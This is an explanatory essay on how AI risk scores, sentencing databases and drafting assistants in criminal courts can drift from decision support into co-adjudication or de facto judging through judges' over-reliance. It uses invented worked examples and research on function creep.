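# Function creep in criminal courts: how AI decision support becomes co-adjudication and de facto judging

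## Criminal court decisions and the AI tools offered to judges

Judges and court staff in criminal courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, search case law, summarise evidence, compare sentences and draft written judgments. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for American judges, defines AI as computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence. This definition is wide enough to cover both a chatbot and a points table that a clerk could fill in by hand. Courts have mostly adopted these tools on the understanding that the software supplies information and a human judge decides. The worry is function creep, in which a tool gradually spreads beyond the use a court approved, without a new decision to allow it. Judges in criminal courts could come to share decision-making with the software, or to sign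 decisions that the software has effectively made.

### Who decides what in a criminal case

Soon after an arrest, a judge or magistrate decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The charges have not yet been proved, so the decision depends largely on predicting whether the defendant will return to court and whether he or she will commit an offence in the meantime. The judge can release the defendant without conditions, impose conditions such as supervision or a money bond, or order detention.

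The judge next rules on what evidence the court may hear, such as whether to exclude a confession that police obtained under pressure. Whoever decides guilt then weighs the remaining evidence, and who that is depends on the court. In England and Wales, virtually all criminal cases start in a magistrates' court, before either lay magistrates, usually three, or a single district judge, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). More serious cases go to the Crown Court, where a jury decides guilt and a judge passes sentence. The government had planned judge-only trials for part of the Crown Court's work but dropped the idea in the autumn of 2026, according to Nation.Cymru's *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*. A tool that only the judge consults therefore cannot directly influence the verdict in a jury trial, but it can in a magistrates'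 court, where the same people find the facts and pass sentence. The Criminal Bar Association warns that the remaining proposed reforms would move 25,000 cases a year to magistrates, 5,500 of them jury trials.

After a conviction, the judge weighs the seriousness of the offence, the offender's record and the purposes of punishment, and sets a sentence. Later, a parole board, rather than the trial judge, usually decides whether the prisoner may serve the rest of the term outside prison, and risk is again central to the decision.

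The law places several duties on the people who make these decisions. A judge must be independent, which means that neither the government nor anyone else may dictate the result. The judge must hear both sides, and each side must have a fair chance to answer the material that may count against it. Both duties appear in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Bail and sentencing also call for an individual assessment, of this defendant and not of defendants in general. Finally, judges give reasons, so that a higher court can find the mistake if there is one. (Juries normally give none, and appeals from their verdicts tend to focus on how the judge ran the trial.)

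AI tools make each of these duties somewhat harder to fulfil. Ugwudike, in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms*, points out that the boundary between the executive and the judiciary blurs when policymakers commission a tool and expect judges to rely on it. She adds that defendants cannot rebut a score if they cannot find out how the tool produced it.

### Risk assessment instruments

A risk assessment instrument is a statistical tool that scores the likelihood of reoffending or of failing to appear in court. In 1928, long before modern AI, the sociologist Ernest Burgess looked for facts about prisoners that correlated with success or failure on parole, tested them on past cases and turned them into a prediction tool. Today's instruments are built in much the same way. They take a short list of recorded facts about a person and produce a number or a label such as "high risk".

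Suppose a county collects the records of several thousand defendants whom its judges released before trial. It fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to estimate how much each recorded fact raises the odds that a defendant missed court or faced a new arrest. The model gives each fact an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means that the odds double when that fact is present and the others stay the same. The county rounds each ratio to a whole number and uses the result as points. Police then arrest Daniel, who is 21, for burglary. He has one earlier conviction and missed a hearing last year, but he has no other charge pending and has never been to prison.

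| Recorded fact (invented instrument) | Odds ratio | Points available | Daniel's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged under 23 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed a hearing in the past two years | 2.8 | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier prison sentence | 1.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 9 | 6 |

The county labels 0 to 3 points low risk, 4 to 6 medium and 7 to 9 high, so the judge sees "6, medium" for Daniel. The model behind the label estimates a probability. If a defendant with none of the listed facts has odds of 0.06 (a chance of about 6%), the model multiplies those odds by 2.1, 1.2 and 2.8 for Daniel, which gives odds of 0.42, or a chance of about 30%. The score sheet adds points instead of multiplying odds, which is cruder but easy to do by hand.

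A pending charge would have raised Daniel's score to 7 points and his label to "high", although his estimated chance of failure would have risen only from 30% to 37%. Somebody had to choose the score at which "high" begins. A lower cut-off puts the label on more people who would have caused no trouble, while a higher one misses more of those who would. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes the choice of threshold as normative rather than empirical. The label a judge sees therefore reflects a policy choice as well as a statistic.

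A 30% risk means that about seventy out of a hundred people with Daniel's record would return to court without incident, and the sheet doesn't show whether he is one of them. Ugwudike argues on this ground that the instruments predict the risk of groups while courts use them to judge individuals, which is hard to reconcile with the duty of individual assessment. A defender of the tools could reply that a judge's hunch also rests on earlier defendants, only less openly. That is a fair point about prediction, but the judge must still consider what is particular to the case.

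Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the instrument's prediction as f(X), a function of the recorded facts X, and the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U stands for relevant things that the records miss, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε stands for noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner in court. A judge who has the score may therefore have more information than the instrument uses and still predict worse, if the noise outweighs the extra information. Beyond prediction, the judge's final decision may also depend on deterrence or retribution, about which a risk score contains no information.

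Most deployed instruments are simple actuarial models of roughly this kind rather than machine-learning systems, in which a computer derives the form of the prediction rule from data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American pretrial instrument, has nine factors, whose weights appear to come from a logistic regression with rounded odds ratios. COMPAS, the commercial instrument at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, seems to approximate a linear formula too, so commercial secrecy hinders inspection more than complexity does. The only advanced machine-learning system that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify in real use served Pennsylvania's parole board. It relied on a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Ugwudike reports that several tools now use more advanced techniques, but she also counts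 logistic regression as machine learning, so part of the disagreement is about vocabulary.

At the bail stage, the judge can receive the score largely as it stands. At sentencing in England and Wales, it arrives inside a pre-sentence report, in which a probation officer sets out the scores and recommends a sentence. These scores draw on housing, employment, family relationships, drug use and attitudes as well as criminal history. Ugwudike cites official figures for 2022 showing that courts imposed 89% of the immediate prison sentences these reports proposed. That figure measures agreement with the probation officer rather than with the score, and an experienced officer may propose the sentence the judge would have imposed anyway.

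### Sentencing databases and generative assistants

A sentencing database takes the features of a conviction (the offence, the plea, the offender's record) and returns the sentences that courts passed in similar cases. A judge dealing with a burglary might learn that half of the prison terms in 200 comparable cases fell between 10 and 20 months (these figures are again invented). A recommender uses the same kind of records to propose a sentence or a narrow range for the current case. This is a small technical addition, but it changes the judge's task from choosing a sentence within the spread of past ones to accepting or departing from a proposal. In both designs, someone has to decide in advance which cases count as similar, and that choice can change the result considerably.

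The recommender design is already used in family law. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals* describes Amica, a free Australian platform that suggests how a separating couple might divide their property. It bases its suggestion on the couple's circumstances, agreements reached by couples in similar situations, and how courts generally handle such disputes. The couple can disagree with the suggestion. In a criminal court, the judge would be the one who could disagree, while the decision would affect the defendant.

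Generative assistants are built on large language models, which produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Given a question or a set of documents, they can write an answer, a summary, a chronology, or a draft order or judgment. Legal research products usually add retrieval, which means the software searches a database of cases and statutes and uses the results to generate its answer, so that the answer comes with authorities a reader can check. Buckland (2025), in *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System*, presents this as a way to make outputs accurate and verifiable. Retrieval helps, but it has not eliminated errors. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites research in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. He also notes that such studies test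 particular tools at a single point in time, and newer products may do better.

For a judge, the kind of error an AI tool makes matters as much as the error rate. Williams separates errors of commission, such as inventing a case, from errors of omission, such as leaving out a controlling authority or a material fact. Omissions are harder to catch because a clerk can expose an invented case by looking up the citation, but can find a missing fact only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to save. The Victorian Law Reform Commission sees the same danger in automated case summaries, which can indirectly shape a decision by leaving out relevant facts or stressing immaterial ones.

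Assistants are also harder to evaluate than risk scores. If the judge releases Daniel, researchers can record whether he turns up at court, but no comparable event shows whether a draft judgment was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give this as a reason for limiting their review to risk assessment, and it helps explain why there is so much more evidence on scores than on drafts.

### Why courts want these tools

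Delay is the hardest argument for court administrators and ministers to ignore. The Crown Court in England and Wales had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, up from 38,341 at the end of 2019, according to the Ministry of Justice. In 2025 the court received 120,693 cases and completed 114,490, so the queue was still growing.

Buckland, a former justice secretary, blames court delays on a shortage of courtrooms, barristers and judges, and on the time people spend going through digital evidence by hand. He wants widespread deployment of AI, and he wrote one of his submissions on the subject with a strategist from Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software. Still, his diagnosis is more specific than the usual appeal to efficiency. If phone records and message logs hold cases up, tools that sort and summarise evidence before trial would help most. It is much less clear that a risk score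 or a sentence recommender would shorten the queue. A quarter of Crown Court trials in 2025 were "ineffective", the ministry's term for a trial that does not go ahead on the day and needs a new date, and software for judges would not solve problems such as a missing witness.

Proponents also argue that AI tools are more consistent than judges. Two judges may treat the same defendant differently, and one judge may treat similar defendants differently when tired, whereas a tool gives the same score to the same facts every time. Proponents add that the tools cost less and reduce human prejudice. The claim about prejudice is weaker than it looks, because the tools draw on police and court records. Ugwudike argues that where the police have arrested members of one group more readily than others, the scores will consistently reproduce that pattern.

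### How many judges use AI

The best recent figures on judges' own use of AI come from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 federal judges, randomly sampled from a population of 1,738, of whom 112 (22.3%) responded. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30.0%. Very few reported using AI for anything close to the decision itself: 4.5% used it to "inform decisions", 1.8% to "make decisions" and 1.8% to draft documents that go on the case file.

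110 judges answered that question, so 1.8% is two people. The answer options weren't defined, so nobody can tell what those two judges meant. Linna, in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), calls the random sample a good foundation for estimates about all federal judges. That seems right for broad estimates, but nearly four in five of the judges sampled didn't reply, so the small percentages deserve little weight. The sample also represents criminal courts imperfectly, since 31 of the respondents were bankruptcy judges.

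The survey probably understates the role of AI for two further reasons. First, all twelve listed tools were chatbots or legal research products, so a judge who reads a risk score every morning could truthfully answer "never". Second, judges were partly guessing about their staff's use. They put the rate of AI legal research by others in their chambers at 39.8%, higher than their own, but some admitted that they did not know what their clerks used. About one in four had no official policy on AI use.

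Going by these figures, the typical federal judge uses AI occasionally to look things up, which is decision support by any definition. Williams reports that the advisory committee of the New York courts would go further and let judges delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. Yet a judge can keep the authority to decide and still rely heavily on what the software produces. Psychologists describe two ways this happens. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without weighing other available information, and anchoring is the influence of a number or proposal seen first on later judgment. Daniel's judge may read "6, medium" before defence counsel has spoken, and another judge may open a finished draft before forming a view of the case. Both are free to disagree with what they read. Whether they do so in practice, or whether a tool that a court approved as help can come to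 decide cases, depends on how judges behave as much as on what the law permits.

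## Decision support, co-adjudication and de facto judging

Most uses of AI in criminal courts fall somewhere between a judge finding a precedent with a search engine, which is help with a decision, and a judge signing a draft judgment without reading it, which is hardly a decision at all. Lawyers disagree about where help ends. A court that approves a tool as "support" needs to decide where it ends, because otherwise the court cannot notice when the tool is doing more than supporting the judge.

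### Six uses of AI in criminal justice

In *Cybercrime and the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Systems for Judicial Decision-Making*, Svantesson advises Commonwealth law ministers and lists six uses of AI. He starts from the Australian Human Rights Commission's definition, which covers any decision that AI has "materially assisted" and that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A bail decision made with a risk score meets this definition, and so would a verdict that a computer reached alone. The Commission notes that AI may be central to one decision and trivial to another, and Svantesson concludes that each use needs its own evaluation.

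He sees limited risk in software that supports "the administration of the judicial process", such as case management systems, budget forecasts and chatbots that give the public legal information. But software that allocates cases to judges, for example, may do so in a biased way. Because some judges are stricter than others, the allocation can affect whether a defendant goes to prison, even though the software has no part in the hearing.

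Decision support is AI output that informs a judge who still forms the judgment alone. An advanced search engine for case law is one example. Svantesson places two other uses in a "grey zone" between support and something stronger: software that proposes how to read an ambiguous statute, and "judge profiling", which gives judges an analysis of their own past decisions.

In co-adjudication, a human judge makes the decision "together with the AI system". In Svantesson's two examples, the software may draft a decision that the judge edits and approves, or it may propose several outcomes, rank them against preset criteria and highlight the most "suitable" one. A "robot judge" "directly and autonomously adjudicates matters". Svantesson describes robot judges as a subject of discussion rather than a current practice.

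His two remaining categories are "AI systems in alternative dispute resolution structures" and AI that facilitates "predictive policing, preventative justice and pre-trial risk assessment". Alternative dispute resolution is mostly used in civil law, but it includes restorative justice, where an offender and a victim try to agree on how to repair the harm. The policing and risk category includes the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which the University of Cambridge developed with the police in Durham, in northern England. The tool used 104,000 custody histories to sort suspects into high, moderate and low risk of offending over the next two years. It advised police custody officers, not judges.

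Administration, decision support, co-adjudication and the robot judge differ in how much the software contributes to a decision, but dispute resolution is a setting and risk assessment is a purpose, so the list does not form a single scale. Svantesson acknowledges that risk assessment may play a role in more than one of the other categories and that some uses may run in parallel. For example, a judge may treat Daniel's "6, medium" as one fact among many. In a court with a standing practice of detaining everyone above 6 points, the same score sheet would leave the judge much less to decide.

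Svantesson also warns that a system introduced for co-adjudication may become the "main adjudicator", and that overreliance may make a system the "de facto judge" even where a court wanted only support. He doesn't define "main adjudicator", but the term most naturally means that the AI system produces the decision and a human at most checks it or hears an appeal. The extreme version is a robot judge whose rulings nobody reviews. Svantesson suggests that ministers consider banning AI as "final arbiter" and giving people a right to appeal any AI decision to a human. Such a ban would still permit main adjudication, since software could decide every case at first instance as long as a human judge heard the appeals.

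Main adjudication is at least open, because the defendant knows that a computer produced the decision and legislators can argue about whether to allow it. De facto judging is officially described as human decision-making, so the defendant and even the judge may not know that there is anything to challenge.

### Sorting tools by task

A finer scale in the legal literature on human oversight sorts tools into six degrees by the task they perform, from clerical work to drafting the judgment. It stops just short of full automation.

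| Task | Example | What the software adds | Nearest category in Svantesson's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before and after the decision | Sorting incoming filings, removing names from a published judgment | Nothing on the merits | Administration |
| Organising | Transcribing a hearing, extracting data from documents | A new arrangement of existing information | Administration or decision support |
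| Summarising | Condensing an expert report | A selection of what matters | Decision support |
| Detecting features | Estimating risk, finding similar cases, flagging a possible lie | Information the judge did not have | Risk assessment or decision support |
| Answering questions about the case | Stating whether certain facts amount to an offence | A legal assessment | The "grey zone" |
| Drafting | Writing one judgment, or several with a recommendation | A proposed decision with reasons | Co-adjudication |

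The two schemes mostly agree at the ends of the table and diverge in the middle. Svantesson does not discuss summaries, which would presumably count as ordinary decision support, like search engines. The scale of tasks improves on a single category of support because it ranks a summary above a transcript. A judge can still find everything in a full transcript, but a summary requires somebody or something to choose what to leave out.

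Risk scores cause a more serious disagreement. The scale of tasks classes them as detection of features, two steps below a draft judgment, because they give the judge information about the defendant without proposing a ruling. Svantesson's separate category leaves their grade open, which seems wiser. Many scores come with a recommendation, and risk is such a large part of a bail decision that an estimate of it comes close to deciding the outcome. At sentencing, the same estimate settles less because risk is only one of several considerations.

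One scale places drafting at the top, and the other places it in the middle. Sorting by task shows only that the software wrote a draft, not what the judge did with it. Svantesson's description of co-adjudication includes the judge's response, which is to edit and approve the draft. Neither scale has a category for a judge who approves the draft without editing it.

Other writers distinguish fewer categories. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German expert platform on AI, arranges uses "with increasing impact", from self-help tools for private individuals to a "(partially) autonomous decision-maker" that handles straightforward cases. Its category of tools that support courts includes both the transcription of proceedings and the analysis of evidence. The next category is the robot judge, with no stage in between at which judge and software share a decision. This makes gradual change harder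 to detect, because a tool's role could grow considerably before anyone had to reclassify it.

The schemes differ mainly because some measure a tool's task and others measure how much of the decision it supplies. A court can establish the task from the tool's specification before buying it. How much of the decision the tool supplies depends on the judges who use it, and can vary from one judge to the next or with the day's caseload. The task is still worth recording because a court can regulate it in advance, but knowing the task isn't enough to determine who made the decision.

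### Five cases near the border

Suppose a statute doubles the maximum sentence for a burglar who "carried a weapon", and Daniel had a screwdriver in his pocket that he had used to force a window. The judge asks an AI assistant whether the screwdriver counts as a weapon. If the assistant sets out the past rulings on each side, the judge still has to choose between them. But if it just answers "yes, because it could cause injury", it has proposed the part of the decision that determines the maximum sentence.

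When an AI system proposes a reading of a statute, it seems to be supporting the judge's decision if the judge tests the reading as sceptically as a lawyer's submission and, preferably, tells both sides about it. The proposal becomes a contribution to the judgment if the judge, pressed for time, adopts it because it sounds right. Prosecutors also propose readings of statutes without being called co-adjudicators, but the defence hears their arguments and can reply, whereas it may never learn what a judge asked a computer in chambers.

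A summary can change the outcome of a case, even though both schemes treat it as a fairly modest form of assistance. Daniel missed a hearing last year because he was in hospital, but the software's summary leaves out the explanation, which is on page 41 of the file. The judge would have excused the absence if the summary had explained it, but instead treats Daniel as unreliable and detains him. The summary contained no recommendation for the judge to reject, and the judge could not correct an omission without knowing about it. Even so, "co-adjudication" seems the wrong word, because the judge did all the weighing, though on an incomplete record, much as if a careless clerk had lost a page.

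A list of possible sentences is harder to classify, and lawyers who agree on the principle may disagree about the same tool. Barnett and Ormerod, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, want courts to encourage "judicial support tools" and to resist "decision-making tools" without exception. Their example of support is a sentencing tool that identifies the appropriate range and outlines what the judge should include in the sentencing remarks, the explanation given in court. They think this makes the distinction "crystal clear", because the tool would not stipulate the sentence.

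The distinction is less clear than that. If the tool also ranked the sentences against preset criteria, it would match Svantesson's description of co-adjudication almost word for word. Sketching the remarks is also close to drafting them. Barnett and Ormerod's line is practical because anyone can check whether the output is one sentence or a range, but a range can be very narrow. A tool that proposes 14 to 15 months for Daniel has not stipulated a sentence, but it leaves the judge a range of only one month. The list may also omit a community sentence, and a judge choosing carefully between three prison terms may not notice that someone has already ruled out every other option.

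A draft signed unchanged is the example that worries people most, but it does not show whether the judge made the decision. One judge reads the evidence, decides to release the defendant, and dictates the outcome and grounds for the software to write up. The draft is accurate, so she signs it. Her colleague opens a finished draft that the software has produced from the file, reads the first and last paragraphs, and signs. The first judge made the decision herself, while the second may not have decided anything. A court could not tell the two apart by counting edits, because neither judge made any, and counting them might encourage the second judge to make trivial changes to the wording.

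A profile of past rulings differs from all of these because it describes the judge rather than Daniel. Suppose it shows that his judge detains 60% of young burglary defendants while her colleagues detain 40%. She may conclude that she has been too strict, or she may find that her court sees more serious cases. Svantesson reports that the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body, would encourage such profiling if it is purely informative and for the judge's exclusive use. The second condition is the important one because, if the president of the court also receives the profile, the average can become a target, and a judge who wants a promotion then has a reason to release Daniel that is unrelated to his case.

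### When the software is the judge in substance

A court could avoid these difficulties by asking only who holds the power to decide. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, the German justice ministry says a human must always make the final decision and answer for it personally, with AI in a supporting role. Legal tests like this establish who is responsible. But on a purely formal reading, the judge who signed after two paragraphs meets this one, because a human took the last step and is accountable for it.

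Researchers at the University of Münster are studying the predictions about offenders that German courts make when they suspend a sentence or release a prisoner early. The German constitution entrusts judicial power to the courts, and the researchers argue that this monopoly is at risk when AI recommendations that are difficult to understand largely shape decisions. Their argument combines two problems, the opacity of the recommendations and their influence on the outcome. Opacity makes de facto judging harder to detect and correct, but a transparent tool can produce it too. Daniel's points table is easy to understand, but it would still determine who goes to jail if a judge followed it in every case without looking further.

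De facto judging means that the AI system determines the outcome in substance, although a human judge holds the legal authority. Four criteria might be used to recognise it, but each fails when used alone.

The most obvious test of whether a tool has decided a case is whether the outcome would have been different without it. This test wrongly includes some cases that the judge decided. If a search engine finds a binding precedent that the judge had missed, and the judge reads it and rules the other way, the tool has changed the outcome but the judge has still made the decision. The test also misses cases that the judge did not decide. A judge who signs the software's draft unread might have reached the same result after a full day's work. Removing the software would then not have changed the outcome, even though no person considered the case. The test also depends on what would have replaced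 the tool. Without it, the judge might have read the whole file, or might have relied just as heavily on a clerk's memorandum.

Independent assessment fits the ordinary idea of judging better. It requires the judge to examine the evidence and arguments and form a view that doesn't simply repeat the tool's. The judge may still see the tool's output, just as judges listen to experts and still assess cases for themselves. But a judge may form an independent view and then not act on it. Suppose Daniel's judge concludes that he should go home, then sees that the tool recommends detention and finds that departing from the recommendation requires written approval from a senior judge who is away until Monday. If she then detains him, her independent assessment has had no effect on the decision.

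That case shows why departure must have been a real option. For this, a judge needs time, access to the material and freedom from penalties for disagreeing, as well as the legal power to depart. Even a real option can go unused. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, describes judges as "in the loop" if they review each output and decide whether to override, disregard or defer to it. A judge who conscientiously reviews every output and defers every time fits that description, and a judge who has stopped reading the outputs appears to fit it too.

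The remaining criterion is that the reasons are the judge's own, meaning that she examined the grounds in the judgment and accepted the outcome because of them. She need not have typed them herself, since a judge who dictates her grounds can also meet this criterion. Svantesson notes that systems built to predict a judge's decision are not designed to formalise legal reasoning, even when their results resemble those of a human judge. A draft can therefore contain plausible reasons that played no part in producing its conclusion. But a judge can fail this criterion even when she makes the decision herself. She may decide by instinct that Daniel should be detained and then ask an assistant for respectable grounds. The parties and the appeal court will then read reasons that did not lead her to the decision.

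The invented cases look like this when set against all four criteria:

| Case | Different outcome without the tool? | Independent assessment? | Departure a real option? | Judge's own reasons? | De facto judging? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine finds a binding precedent, and the judge reads and applies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge signs an unread draft but would have ruled the same way | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
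| Judge wants to release but cannot obtain approval to depart | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Judge decides alone and takes the grounds from an assistant | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge decides on a summary that omits the hospital stay | Yes | Only of what the summary contains | Not on the missing point | Yes | Partly |

No single column matches the verdicts in the last column. Independent assessment fails as a test where the judge formed her own view but could not act on it, and a real option to depart fails where the judge signed a draft she had not read. The two work better together, because de facto judging occurs when either is missing and the judge adopts the tool's outcome. Difference is useful mainly for research across many cases. A lack of the judge's own reasons is a warning sign, and also a fault in itself because appeals depend on reasons.

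A more direct question is what the judge would have done if the tool had recommended the opposite on the same file. The judge who signed the draft without reading it would have signed the opposite draft too. The judge who needed approval would have released Daniel if the tool had recommended release. In both cases the outcome depends on the tool, regardless of the evidence. The judge with the precedent would have looked up a false one and discarded it, so that outcome depends on the law. The summary falls in between, because selecting different facts might have changed the ruling, but the judge would not have accepted just any ruling.

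Researchers can't test this question in real cases, because a court can't give judges deliberately wrong recommendations about people in custody. They can use mock cases, which are somewhat less realistic. The question also applies to each decision separately, or even to part of one. For example, software may in effect determine the length of a sentence while the judge alone decides that prison is necessary. The same tool may also be the de facto judge for cases on the Friday list but only a reference during the rest of the week.

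### Agreement and influence

Most courts that record anything about a tool's use record the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the tool's recommendation. Measured rates for risk scores are a separate topic. The arithmetic of a hypothetical trial helps show what agreement rates can reveal about the tool's influence.

A court randomly divides 2,000 bail cases into two groups of 1,000. Software recommends release or detention in every case. In one group, the judge sees the recommendation before ruling, while in the other, the court stores it out of the judge's sight. Judges who see the recommendation match it in 700 cases, and judges who don't see it match it in 650.

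The agreement rate in the first group is 70%, and a newspaper might report that the software decides seven cases in ten. But judges who knew nothing of the recommendation matched it 65% of the time anyway. The net pull of the tool is the difference between the two rates:

700/1,000 − 650/1,000 = 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Showing the recommendation therefore added 50 matches per 1,000 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 90 if each case is treated as independent. The true range would be wider, because the same judges decide many of the cases and each tends to decide similarly from one case to the next. A court that ran the experiment with 200 cases would learn very little about the effect.

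The 650 matches don't show that judges and software weigh cases the same way, either. If a tool recommends release in 80% of cases and judges release 75% of defendants, they will match in 65% of cases even if their choices are unrelated. Both would choose release in 60% of cases (0.80 × 0.75) and detention in another 5% (0.20 × 0.25). Chance alone can produce high agreement when one outcome is much more common than the other.

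The comparison between the groups removes this coincidental agreement, which is why it is so much better than a raw rate. But it yields a net figure, and opposite reactions can cancel out within it. Some judges move towards a recommendation when they see it. Others move away, perhaps because they distrust the software, or because a "low risk" label prompts them to look for what it missed. The trial shows only that the first reaction was more common than the second by 50 cases in 1,000. All the following patterns fit its results:

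| Per 1,000 cases | Few reactions | Some reactions | Many reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge matches only if shown the recommendation | 50 | 150 | 350 |
| Judge matches only if not shown it | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Judge matches either way | 650 | 550 | 350 |
| Judge differs either way | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Decisions that the recommendation changed | 50 | 250 | 650 |

In every column, the judges who see the recommendation match it in 700 of 1,000 decisions, and the judges who don't see it match it in 650. The recommendation could therefore have changed anywhere from 50 to 650 decisions. The maximum is unlikely, because it requires that no judge would decide against the recommendation both when shown it and when not shown it. A number in the lower half of the range seems more plausible, but the two totals aren't enough to determine it.

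The direction in which judges react to the tool matters even more to defendants. Suppose the tool recommends detention in 500 of 1,000 cases and release in the rest. Judges who cannot see the recommendations agree with 300 of those for detention and 350 of those for release. Judges who can see them agree with 400 and 300. Total agreement is still 650 and 700, so the net pull is still 5 points. But judges without the tool detain 450 people, including 150 the tool would have released, while judges with it detain 600. Detentions rise by a third, which the agreement rate barely reflects. Evaluations of such tools should therefore measure outcomes as well as agreement.

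Averages also hide differences between judges. Imagine that ten judges each decided 100 cases after seeing the recommendation. Three might have matched it every time, while the other seven matched it in 400 of their 700 cases, or 57%. The total is again 700 matches. The software is plainly not determining the decisions in seven of the courtrooms, but it may be in the other three. A perfect match would need further investigation, since a judge could also agree with all 100 recommendations after reading each case carefully.

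The comparison misses any AI influence that is the same in both groups. If every judge works from the same AI summary, and the summary leaves out Daniel's hospital stay, he is worse off whether or not his judge also sees a recommendation. The difference between the groups measures only the effect of the recommendation.

Counting matches can also miss changes within a category. Suppose a sentencing tool recommends 10 to 20 months in prison and the court counts any sentence in that range as agreement. Judges who don't see the range might impose 12 months on average, and judges who do see it might impose 16. Both groups could have the same agreement rate, even though the second group's average sentence is four months longer. Similarly, two bail releases can count as equal although one comes with a curfew and an electronic tag.

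A score can influence even a judge who rejects it. A judge who reads "6, medium" may decide that Daniel is a high risk and detain him. The record shows an override, but the tool has helped to frame the decision, and the judge may have spent most of the hearing on the chance of failure and little on the job that Daniel will lose. Svantesson cites a worry about "datafication", in which attention to seemingly objective data changes how the legal system operates. If that happens, the score itself matters less than the hearing's focus on risk.

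Judges also learn from the tools they use, so after a year with a score they may know roughly which defendants the tool labels "high" and treat them accordingly even when they cannot see the score. In the invented trial, the matches in the group without recommendations might then rise from 650 to 690 while the other group stayed at 700. The measured pull would fall from 5 points to 1, although the tool's influence on the judges' thinking had grown. Comparing against judges who had never worked with the software would avoid this problem, but such judges are harder to find once a whole court system has adopted it.

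## Function creep: new purposes and growing weight

The term "function creep" comes from research on surveillance and data processing, where it usually means that an organisation collects data for one purpose and later uses them for another. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who calls such repurposing "all but irresistible". Statistical techniques are easy to reuse, so a method that predicts which customers will switch phone companies can also help to look for terrorists. Risk scores are easy to reuse too, because the points in the table that estimates whether Daniel will miss a hearing can be added up in the same way at any later stage of his case.

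Researchers disagree about what drives function creep. Bøge and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, contrast a common view, that surveillance technology spreads through society by a logic of its own, with the work of Dahl and Sætnan, who attribute creep to creative users. Dahl and Sætnan studied forensic DNA databases, which Britain and Norway put to wider uses in the name of security. According to AI Digital Ethics Utrecht's *function creep*, a university course page, this unintentionally revealed unknown family ties to some people. The emphasis on users seems right for courts, because a risk score reaches a new kind of hearing only if a probation officer attaches it to a report or a lawyer quotes it.

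Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", but Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that nobody had analysed the concept. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". A change is transformative if it alters what kind of thing the system is supposed to do, not just how much it does. Using bail scores to set prison terms would qualify, but scoring twice as many bail defendants would not. The change is imperceptible if people take it for more of the same, and contestable because they therefore never debated it as they should have. In a longer abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, Koops says that function creep differs from innovation because the change goes unacknowledged.

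Years later, it is hard to establish whether anyone noticed a change, but easier to find out whether anyone with authority decided on it. The absence of a new decision is therefore the more practical test for a court.

### A changed purpose and a changed weight

Svantesson also defines function creep by purpose, as the expansion of a system's use beyond its original purposes. Yet the route he warns of, from support through co-adjudication to main adjudication, is mostly about judges giving more weight to a system's output. A sentencing recommender could go the whole way while still only proposing sentences, as the court bought it to do, if judges came to rely more on its proposals. The term therefore covers both new purposes and growing weight, and either can occur without the other.

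When a tool moves to a new purpose, the court uses the same output to answer a different question. Suppose court staff calculate Daniel's score, "6, medium," in March for his bail hearing. In November, after his conviction, the prosecutor cites the same score as a reason to send him to prison. The county built its tool from the records of people awaiting trial, so the score is not reliable evidence about the years after a sentence.

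Judges may give the score more weight while still using it only for bail. At first they read it after hearing both sides. Two years later, the court's standard form has a box for explaining any release at 6 points or more, lawyers spend most of the hearing on the score, and senior judges ask colleagues why they departed from it. Each step was small, and nobody decided that the score should normally prevail.

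Sentencing databases could become more influential in the same way. Svantesson cites the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, which asked whether a "standard" derived from the number of past decisions might become a new source of law. If judges must justify every departure from the average of 200 burglary sentences, that average has authority that no legislature or higher court gave it.

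Some changes resemble function creep but differ from it because legislators openly adopt them. Kentucky requires sentencing judges to consider the results of a defendant's risk and needs assessment, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). That law may be unwise, but legislators voted for it and can repeal it. Open lawmaking also leaves a record of objections, which anyone who later proposes an extension has to answer. For example, Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) quotes a committee on terrorism that thought it "hardly thinkable" to extend certain surveillance powers to serious crime in general.

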